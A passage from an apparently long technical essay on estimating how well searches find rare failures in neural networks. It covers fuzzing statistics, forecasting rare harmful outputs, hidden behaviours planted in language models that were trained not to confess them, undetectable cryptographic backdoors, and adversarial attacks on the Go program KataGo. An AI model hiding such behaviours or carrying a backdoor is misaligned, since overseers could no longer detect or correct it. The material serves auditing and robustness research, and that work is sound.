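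To see why, we can remove one input at random from the sample and treat it as the next to arrive. Its kind is new to the remaining sample only if it appeared exactly once in the full sample. The Good–Turing estimate is the proportion of inputs whose kind appeared exactly once.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzing, which automatically tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image library and sorted the inputs by the path they took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, nothing had crashed and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 per million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 per million. An input that crashes the program would count as a new kind, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input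 causes a crash. Böhme uses it to assess the "residual risk" of a campaign that has found no crashes.

As a bound on crashes alone, this is loose. If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a bound of 0.05 per million after 12 hours. Good–Turing is more useful for measuring how much behaviour the tests have missed, and ten-digit addition illustrates the difference.

We can sort the sums by their column labels. The units column has two possible labels and each of the other nine columns has three, so there are 2 × 3^9 = 39,366 patterns. In a million random sums, about 4,400 patterns should appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a further sum has a pattern the test did not include is 0.44 per cent, or about one in 230. About 8,300 patterns will not have appeared, almost certainly including the full chain of carries.

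If the network got all million sums right, the limit on its failure rate is 3 per million even though the test missed some patterns, because new patterns kept turning up during the test and it got those right too. The missing patterns won't cause errors if the network follows the column procedure, but they may if it relies on a collection of heuristics.

The estimate also depends on how the inputs were generated. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing (2018)* interprets the residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed. This interpretation assumes that the attacker has no more resources than the tester and no more efficient fuzzer, so it doesn't cover an attacker with a better idea of where to look.

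Many fuzzers also keep inputs that reached new code and modify them, which raises the probability of finding a given error over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk for these fuzzers, and that a tester who relies on them might stop orders of magnitude too early.

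With independent inputs, the estimate can instead be too high. If testers count pieces of code rather than whole paths, a single input may reach many new pieces at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which one run reaches 23 pieces of code and the standard estimate is 23, although a probability can't exceed 1. They count the inputs that reach a piece of code seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves, and this reduces the median error to a fifth.

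### Forecasting failures from near misses

A language model usually chooses its output at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in a test may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test would not show. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

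For example, suppose one prompt in a hundred has p of at least e^-16, or about one in nine million, and one in a thousand has p of at least e^-8, or about one in 3,000. The exponent halves between prompts of the first kind and prompts ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have p of at least e^-4, nearly 2 per cent, and one in 100,000 will have p of at least e^-2, about 14 per cent. A test of a thousand prompts, with one answer to each, would probably have shown no failure.

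Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts meant to extract information about dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

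The forecasts depend on an assumption about the tail, the few prompts with the highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume that the fraction of prompts above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises, as in the tail of a Gumbel distribution. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and minima, gives this some support, because under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three types of distribution, including the Gumbel. But the theory doesn't establish which of the three applies here, or whether a thousand prompts are enough to reach the tail. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training. They acknowledge that forecasts based on ten scores are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

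*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* also estimates a risk for each prompt and uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk among n new prompts. If a fraction q of prompts has a risk above some threshold, at least one of n prompts exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. This is the same formula as for the power of random testing, but when no prompt in the test exceeds the threshold, q has to be estimated from the assumed tail.

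Other methods try to reach the rare events instead of extrapolating to them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let a model begin many answers and periodically shift the sampling effort towards the beginnings that, judging by the model's internal activity, look most likely to end in the rare failure. Estimates based on internal activity can also need assumptions about the tail of the distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a few extreme values in the activity can distort these estimates, mostly by making rare events look more probable than they are.

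The tail assumption is least convincing for gaps. It is reasonable if the worst prompts are more extreme versions of prompts that already gave the model some trouble. But an adder that lacks only the rule for a full chain of carries could be almost certain of the right answer on every ordinary sum. The ten highest failure probabilities in a random test would then come from ordinary sums, and a line through them would not reveal the gap. A change in the kind of prompt causes a similar problem, because Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. They point out that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

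## The power and coverage of a directed search

Random tests almost never reach a rare gap, so people looking for one choose inputs they expect the network to fail on. A directed search does this systematically, choosing each new input based on the network's earlier answers, its internal activity or a theory of how it works. Because these inputs are not a random sample, the formula for the power of random testing doesn't apply. The number of inputs tried and how widely they ranged are easy to report, but neither measures the search's power.

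### Effort, coverage and power

Effort is the number of inputs tried, or the time and computation used to try them. Coverage is the share of the domain, or of the kinds of input, that the search examines or could have reached. A search can have high effort or high coverage and still have low power.

Suppose a domain divides into 1,000 families of inputs, and the network fails in only one of them, on 1 per cent of that family's inputs. Each family is equally likely to be the one where it fails.

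| Search | Inputs tried | Families covered | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion inputs from one family | 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One input from each family | 1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 300 inputs from each family | 300,000 | 100% | 95% |

The first search makes a million times as many attempts as the second but has a tenth of its power. The second reaches every family but misses the gap 99 times out of 100, because it tries only one input per family. If the network failed on every input in the family with the gap, the same thousand inputs would certainly reveal the failure.

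A search can also have high power and hardly any coverage. The single question 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445 exposes every ten-digit adder that fails when a carry runs through all the columns.

Coverage also depends on how the tester sorts the inputs. In a fraction of a second, a tester could try one ten-digit sum for each of the 39,366 patterns of column labels. This would expose an adder that fails on all sums of some pattern. But 7 + 2 and 5 + 4 have the same label because both sum to 9, so the test might miss an adder that passes a carry correctly through 5 + 4 but not through 7 + 2.

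### Measuring power with planted gaps

Software engineers have long evaluated their tests by deliberately adding faults to programs. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program with one small change in each, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The engineers run their tests on every copy, called a mutant, and count how many they catch. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, trace the justification for this method to two assumptions from the 1970s. One is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble real mistakes. The other, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors will also catch more complex ones. Studies of ordinary software, including one at Google, support using mutants as substitutes for real bugs.

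The same method works for a search on a neural network.

(1) Choose a kind of gap, such as failure on long chains of carries.

(2) One can make networks that have it by altering the weights of copies of the network under test, or by training new networks on a set of questions that leaves out or mislabels the relevant cases.

(3) Check that each of these networks fails on the chosen inputs. Those that do can serve as positive controls, which are networks with a known gap.

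(4) The searchers should receive the controls mixed with networks that don't have the gap, without knowing which is which, and should have the same time and tools as in the real search.

(5) Count the controls in which the searchers find the gap, and the other networks in which they wrongly report one.

The first count gives the power s, and the second gives the rate of false alarms. Both estimates need a fair number of networks. If searchers find the gap in 9 of 10 controls, the 95 per cent interval for the power runs from about 0.55 to 0.997, so the likelihood ratio 1/(1 − s) could be from about 2 to 400. If they find the gap in all of 30 controls, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent for the miss rate, so the ratio is at least about 10.

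Step (3) is necessary because leaving a case out of training doesn't always create a gap. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes an experiment in which the training data never showed the output for one entry of a small rule. The rule was parity, whose output flips whenever a single bit of the input flips. All the nearest neighbours of the missing entry therefore had the opposite output, and guessing by similarity would have given the wrong answer. A two-layer transformer still recovered the entry, with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only when training also gave it an indirect signal from later results that depended on that entry. A tester who had counted this network as a positive control would have wrongly concluded that the search had missed a gap.

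Measuring a search's power also has to include the searchers' preparation. An adaptive attack, like those on Go programs, is a directed search that its makers develop or retrain against the network under test. To measure its power, they would have to repeat that work on each control. If they only tried the finished attack on the controls, they would probably underestimate its power.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

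In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a large scale, training versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else. Another is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation. Like gaps, these behaviours are failures on a class of related inputs, but they arise because the training added a rule instead of leaving one out. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it. This gave 56 models.

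The searcher was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent that chose its own next steps. It questioned each target and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best of the additional tools. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings of a text for the target to continue.

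These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. One model withholds information when users might harm animals, and another defers to users who are wrong. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the first behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the second in 17. When it could also read conversations generated by an automated auditing program, it identified the first less often, in 37 runs, and the second more often, in 41. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that agents with these conversations relied on them too heavily and explored less on their own.

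Some failures occurred because the agents didn't recognize counterexamples they already had, not because the search lacked coverage. One model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries the agents received described this, but the agents mistook it for flattery and guessed wrong.

The success rates don't translate directly into likelihood ratios. Every target had a planted behaviour and the agent always submitted ten guesses, so the rates don't measure how often it would report a behaviour in a clean model.

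The controls need checking here too. In a later experiment, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller models from the same collection before using them to test a new method. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions fixed in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, it had to show the behaviour more than half the time, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between its rate and the original model's had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed.

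The new method then worked on all seven, but that result is compatible with a power as low as 65 per cent. The screening also removed models that showed their behaviour weakly or rarely, which are likely to be the hardest to catch, so the result is good evidence only about clear, frequent failures.

### Are planted gaps easier to find?

The main weakness of all these measurements is that a planted gap may be easier to find than a natural one. Training a finished model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that an ordinary training run would not. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own models, and the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the gap was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

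In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models within each group showed the quirk about equally often when triggered. They then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity on unrelated prompts. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another network's activity in words.

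The oracle method identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models. The researchers also made distilled models by training a clean model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. The method succeeded only 16.3 per cent of the time in these, although the quirk was just as strong. The rate was 10.8 per cent when they mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training examples have an unnatural style, which leaves a recognisable mark on the model.

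If the probability of a quirk is 0.5 before the search, a failed search with a power of 0.411 lowers it to 0.37, while one with a power of 0.163 lowers it only to 0.46. Someone who measured the power on directly trained models and applied it to the harder kind would be too confident that the quirk was absent. The experiment is limited because the models had only about a billion weights and the tools read internal activity instead of looking for inputs that cause failures. But the agent in *AuditBench* mostly worked by talking to its targets, and its success also depended heavily on how the targets had acquired the behaviour.

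Ahmed and colleagues compared planted faults with 86 real ones from public datasets, all mistakes in training programs or training data. They trained networks with each real fault, networks with the fault repaired, and mutants of the repaired version, then checked which test inputs exposed which networks. If an input exposed a mutant, the probability that it also exposed the corresponding real fault was typically between 0.5 and 0.6 when the mutation came before training. Of all the inputs that exposed either the mutant or the real fault, typically only 15 to 25 per cent exposed both.

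Mutants made by altering an already trained network were less realistic on both measures. But they take much less computation to make, because each one doesn't require training a new network. Earlier work that Ahmed and colleagues cite estimated the reduction at a factor of about 150. For a large model, even one retraining may take too much computation, so the less realistic mutants may be the only practical way to measure the power of a search.

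Researchers can reasonably treat power measured on planted gaps as an optimistic estimate, plant the gaps in several ways, and use the lowest figure. For addition, a better option is to run a new search method on Neural GPU networks, which acquired their gap on long carries through ordinary training. This would still measure the method's power only against a known gap.

### Coverage of the network's parts

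A search's coverage can be measured on a single network, without the many networks needed to measure its power. In ordinary software, engineers often record which lines of code their tests have run. Such a record is nearly useless for a neural network, because the program that runs it executes almost the same lines whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold.

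Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, illustrate the definition with a network of six neurons, scaling each neuron's activity to lie between 0 and 1. Four neurons count as active at a threshold of 0, giving 67 per cent coverage, but only one does at a threshold of 0.75, giving 17 per cent. The measure seemed to show how much ordinary tests leave out. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7 to 83.6 per cent of the neurons, depending on the network.

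Harel-Canada and colleagues then asked whether test sets with higher coverage find more failures. They searched for slight alterations to images that would cause errors in eight networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or steer a car. They added a term to the search that favoured alterations that activate more neurons. Across 2,095 test sets, they examined 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the success of the search. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

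Part of this may come from the method, since one small change to an image had to both fool the network and activate more neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they don't claim it is useless. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already raised a similar doubt. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. The searches that achieved high coverage were also looking for failures, and they probably found the faults for that reason rather than because of the coverage.

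Neuron coverage has a more basic problem with gaps, because no neuron corresponds to a rule that the network never learned. The one-layer adder could have every neuron active on simple sums and still get 555 + 446 wrong. Line coverage has the same limitation in ordinary software, because no test can run a line that the programmer forgot to write.

Researchers have since proposed many replacements, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many of them. Some divide each neuron's range of activity into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Surprise coverage measures how unusual the network's response to each test input is compared with its responses to the training data, and how much of the range from familiar to strange the tests cover. NLC, a measure from 2023, tracks how the neurons in a layer vary together.

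In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested old and new coverage measures on transformers that process language. They added error-causing inputs to a test set and compared the gain in coverage with the gain from inputs containing only harmless noise. The difference was 0.32 per cent, so coverage rose almost entirely because the inputs were new rather than because they caused errors. Using coverage to guide the search increased the number of failures found by less than 5 per cent. The measures were much better at telling varied test sets from repetitive ones, which is useful for assessing a test set but does not show how well a search finds failures.

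Another approach measures coverage of the inputs instead of the network. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) describes a method that represents each input by a few underlying features and counts how many combinations of features the tests include. It reports that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. The column labels of an addition also describe inputs by their features, but the features are chosen by hand. These labels work well because they come from a theory of what makes a sum difficult, but they miss any source of difficulty that the theory leaves out.

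### Searches guided by a model of the mechanism

A theory of how the network works can guide a search even more directly. Once researchers knew how the one-layer adder handles carries, they could predict its failure on 555 + 446 without trying any random sums. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) automated this kind of reasoning for networks that decide whether a string of symbols follows a rule.

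Their theory of the network is a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between states, and accepts or rejects the string based on its final state. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The networks were recurrent, so they also read one symbol at a time, but they kept track of what they had read in a long list of numbers.

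Weiss and colleagues used Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm to extract an automaton from a network. The algorithm learns an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a complete hypothesis agrees with the automaton on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ. The algorithm uses that string to improve its hypothesis, then tries again. If both kinds of query are answered correctly, it always ends with exactly the right automaton.

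Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. An equivalence query is harder, because guaranteeing a correct "yes" would require a search with a power of 1 against every possible difference. There are infinitely many strings, and any real search tries only a finite number of them, so a "yes" based on finding no difference is a guess that none exists.

Weiss and colleagues made this guess more reliable by comparing two simplified models of the network. One was the automaton that Angluin's algorithm proposed. They built the other by dividing the network's possible internal states into regions and treating each region as a single state. When the two models disagreed about a string, at least one was wrong about the network, so they ran the network on that string to find out which. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string answered the equivalence query. If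 the regions were too coarse, the program split one of them and continued.

When the automaton and the network disagree on a string, either could be wrong, so Weiss and colleagues checked the network's answers on these strings against the rule it was supposed to have learned. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The guided search soon found that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. A random search found no new disagreements in 400 seconds. Random strings hardly ever look like email addresses, so the network and almost any proposed automaton will both reject them.

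The guided search also found an error in a network trained to recognise balanced brackets, which had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The search tried deeper and deeper nesting until it reached an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The random search never got beyond shallow nesting.

The approximate equivalence query can still fail. In 54 experiments with random automata, the method recovered exactly the intended rule 36 times. Once it stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The method also becomes very slow when a network has learned something complicated, although Weiss and colleagues point out that this is a sign of trouble if the intended rule is simple. Their experiments show that the search finds errors in networks with perfect test scores, but they don't measure its power, because nobody knows how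 many errors it missed.

### Language models as searchers

Until recently, a directed search needed either a specialised algorithm or a person with good ideas. Language-model agents can now read a specification, guess where a program might violate it and write the tests. Most of the evidence comes from searches for bugs in ordinary programs, whose specifications are clearer than those for language models.

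Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to find them by property-based testing. In this method, the tester writes a rule that every output should satisfy and a program that generates random inputs, and a tool then looks for inputs that break the rule. Their example is a sorting program that loses numbers when a list contains duplicates. The rule is that the output must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, and random lists with duplicates soon expose the bug. But ordinary random inputs almost never triggered the bugs in the benchmark, so the agents had to work out from the documentation which inputs to generate.

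When the researchers told the agents to use this method, the agents found between 42.1 and 83.4 per cent of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 per cent, but with a more open-ended instruction it stopped after exposing a single bug. A searcher's power can therefore depend heavily on how it understands its task. Different agents also missed different bugs, so combining their searches increased coverage. Together, all sixteen combinations of model and instruction reliably found 99.5 per cent of the bugs, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single combination by the same measure.

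These rates come from a selected set of bugs. Jing and colleagues dropped problems that two reference models both solved completely, which made the benchmark harder. They also included only bugs that property-based testing can find in principle, while some natural bugs may be impossible to find this way.

Agents also find bugs that nobody planted. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports 180 bugs that an agent found in ten programs. The developers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet decided on the rest. Only 24 were crashes, unhandled errors or hangs, so a search for only those failures would have missed most of the bugs. The agent needed a specification to recognise the others as bugs.

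The low number of rejections shows that the agent's reports are usually right, but not how many bugs it missed, which is why Jing and colleagues planted theirs. The duplicates may help estimate this. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, too late for the reports to be in the model's training data. If those people had reported 200 bugs in the same programs, the agent would have found 22 per cent of them. That figure would probably overestimate its power against natural bugs, because bugs that are easy for people to find are often easy for an agent too.

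### Failures that no efficient search can find

Cryptography can probably hide some failures from any efficient search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give a network a backdoor, a hidden failure that only someone with a secret key can trigger. One construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Roughly, the altered network behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would amount to forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do.

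For certain kinds of network, access to the weights doesn't help either. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered network from one that an honest trainer produced with the same method and data. A search could therefore reliably find every gap planted to test it and still have almost no power to find this one.

The proof concerns deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a signature check by accident. The proof doesn't show that natural gaps are hard to find. But it rules out a search that is both efficient and powerful against every possible gap, so anyone who relies on a failed search needs another reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the network.

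## Go programs that survived one search and lost to the next

The leading programs for the board game Go had weaknesses that nobody planted and that years of play against strong opponents did not expose. A new kind of search then found these weaknesses one after another, and it found more each time people tried to fix them.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty is in atari. The game ends when the players pass one after the other, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

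KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a tree search, called look-ahead here to distinguish it from a search for counterexamples. The network assigns a probability to each possible next move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. Look-ahead repeatedly follows a line of possible moves, favouring those that look good and those it has tried little, until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. Each repetition is called a visit, and after a set number of visits KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. KataGo learned by playing against itself, with the network trained to predict the winner and the moves that look-ahead favours.

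Nobody knows the perfect move in Go except in some small endgames, so a loss doesn't by itself show that KataGo made a mistake it should have avoided, since it would also lose to a stronger player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore looked for an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Such an opponent must be exploiting a weakness particular to KataGo.

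Before Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses, there was good reason to think that no opponent could easily beat it. Self-play should have exposed any easy way to win, and training should then have removed the weakness. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Professionals and enthusiasts had also used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses.

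### An easy exploit that hid a harder one

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved.

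The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13 per cent of the GPU-days used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and won on points because an area containing the adversary's stones didn't count as KataGo's territory.

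Human players would have treated the scattered stones as captured and awarded KataGo the game. Whether this loss is a counterexample therefore depends on the specification, which here is the scoring rules. The pass was a blunder under the rules used, and Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for playing in a more human way.

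In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers patched KataGo with a hand-written rule that stops it from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary they had trained before the patch then lost every game. When they repeated the whole attack against the patched program, they got a very different adversary. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network without look-ahead, and all 1,000 games when they removed the patch.

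The second weakness had therefore been there all along. The first search missed it because training rewards all wins equally, so an adversary that already wins nearly every game by one method isn't pushed towards another. The second attack took 2,223 GPU-days, over a hundred times as many as the first. A search that stops at its first success can reveal a lot about the weakness that is easiest to find without revealing any others.

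### The cyclic attack

The new adversary places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring, gradually fills its liberties and captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Someone who has played Go for a few months might well see the danger.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. Even with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made a losing move with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

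The adversary plays at about the level of a beginner. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and won 14 of 15 against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The adversary learned to beat KataGo with look-ahead only late in training. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it consistently beat the latest network without look-ahead, using a cruder method that left many stones in atari. From about 270 million steps it mostly used rings, but it struggled against KataGo with look-ahead until nearly 500 million. If the researchers had stopped at 400 million, KataGo with look-ahead would have largely survived a long, adaptive search that used a lot of compute.

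### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against such attacks. They also estimated that the original cyclic attack took 10 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, rather than the 14 per cent estimated by Wang and colleagues.

In the first defence, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from ring positions he had chosen by hand. This began in December 2022, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against the network of December 2023. One used a different kind of ring. The other used no ring and relied on what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group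 that had seemed lost survives. The network's input marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

Wu added positions from both attacks to the training, and by May 2024 both attacks had nearly stopped working. But a third adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, beat the new network.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but not the ninth, which they had trained against it. They also trained an attacker that had never met the earlier defenders, starting from an early version of the original adversary. It found another ring and won most games when the defender's look-ahead was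 modest.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the board within one layer, so it might judge a large ring better. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of their games. A version retrained against the transformer won 78 per cent.

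| Defended network | Wins for earlier attacks | Wins for new attacks | Computation behind the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% (original ring) | 91% at 512 visits (gift) | 6% |
| | | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 (ring) | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 0% at 512 visits (gift), 3% at 4,096 (ring) | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 (ninth attacker) | 26% |
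| | | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 (separate attacker) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The visit counts are for the defended program, and the adversaries always used 600. The last column gives the adversary's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defended network's training. The transformer's figure is high mainly because the transformer itself had little training. Training it took 563 GPU-days, and retraining the old adversary against it took 409.

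The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, and these experiments don't show whether those networks have the same gap. The May 2024 network still evaluates ordinary positions well. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses it to sort 200,000 positions from games between strong players into winning and losing ones. The gap hardly matters in normal play because rings are very rare there.

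### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Every defended network did well against the earlier attacks and lost to an adversary trained against it. This is expected for the networks that had trained against the earlier attacks, because a search has almost no power left to find weaknesses once developers have trained against it. The transformer had not trained against any attack. It had the same kind of weakness, but the original adversary mostly failed against it because the adversary's moves suited a different network. A fixed attack can therefore fail either because the weakness is gone or because the attack doesn't suit the new network, and its win rate doesn't distinguish the two.

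An opponent at beginner level should never beat a program of professional strength, so the old attacks' few wins were a warning, even at a rate of 2.5 per cent. At that rate, the program has a 92 per cent chance of losing at least once in a hundred games. Tseng and colleagues similarly note that their defenders rarely reached a 100 per cent win rate, even against the weak attackers they had trained on. That is a success if the goal is a low error rate, but anyone looking for a gap should examine the lost games.

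Adaptive attacks can also miss a gap. The ninth attacker won 42 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 65,536 visits, so the defender was vulnerable even with deep look-ahead. But two of the adversaries trained separately against it won only 4 and 5 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and their progress had stalled. Those two results alone would have made the defender look fairly safe. Of the six new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues compare, three still worked against deep look-ahead and three didn't. If we treat these as six trials on networks with a known gap, one such search has a power of about a half, and its failure favours "no gap" by a factor of only about 2. Six is a very small sample. All six also started from adversaries that had already learned to beat some version of KataGo, so a search from scratch might well do worse.

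The amount of computation a successful attack needs is more informative than whether a program survives an old attack. By that measure, the defences evidently made the gap harder to exploit. An adversary trained with 10 per cent of KataGo's training computation had a 97 per cent win rate against the undefended program at 4,096 visits. Against the nine-round defender, an adversary trained with 26 per cent had a win rate of only 59 per cent. Wang and colleagues had also found that retraining their adversary against Wu's first defence took more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack had.

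The compute needed to train a successful attack is a noisy measure of a network's robustness. The adversary with the oblong ring needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to beat the May 2024 network, while its predecessor had needed 1,098 against the less heavily defended network of December 2023. The human expert also found the newer attack easier when he copied both by hand against the December network. The older one took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, while the newer one worked on his third attempt at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues guess that the older adversary learned more slowly because it trained against a long series of opponents and happened on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. The least compute used by any known attack is also only an upper limit on the compute required, since a better method may need much less.

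Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new weaknesses took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders to fix known ones, but the attackers kept succeeding. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, and that more efficient ways of finding varied attacks would therefore help the defence.

### A missing concept or a limit on counting

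The losses to rings could reflect a gap in KataGo's network, if it lacks a general concept of a group's liberties and relies on a rule that works for most groups but not for rings. Or the network may have the right procedure but be unable to carry it out exactly around a long loop, because it has a fixed number of layers for passing information along.

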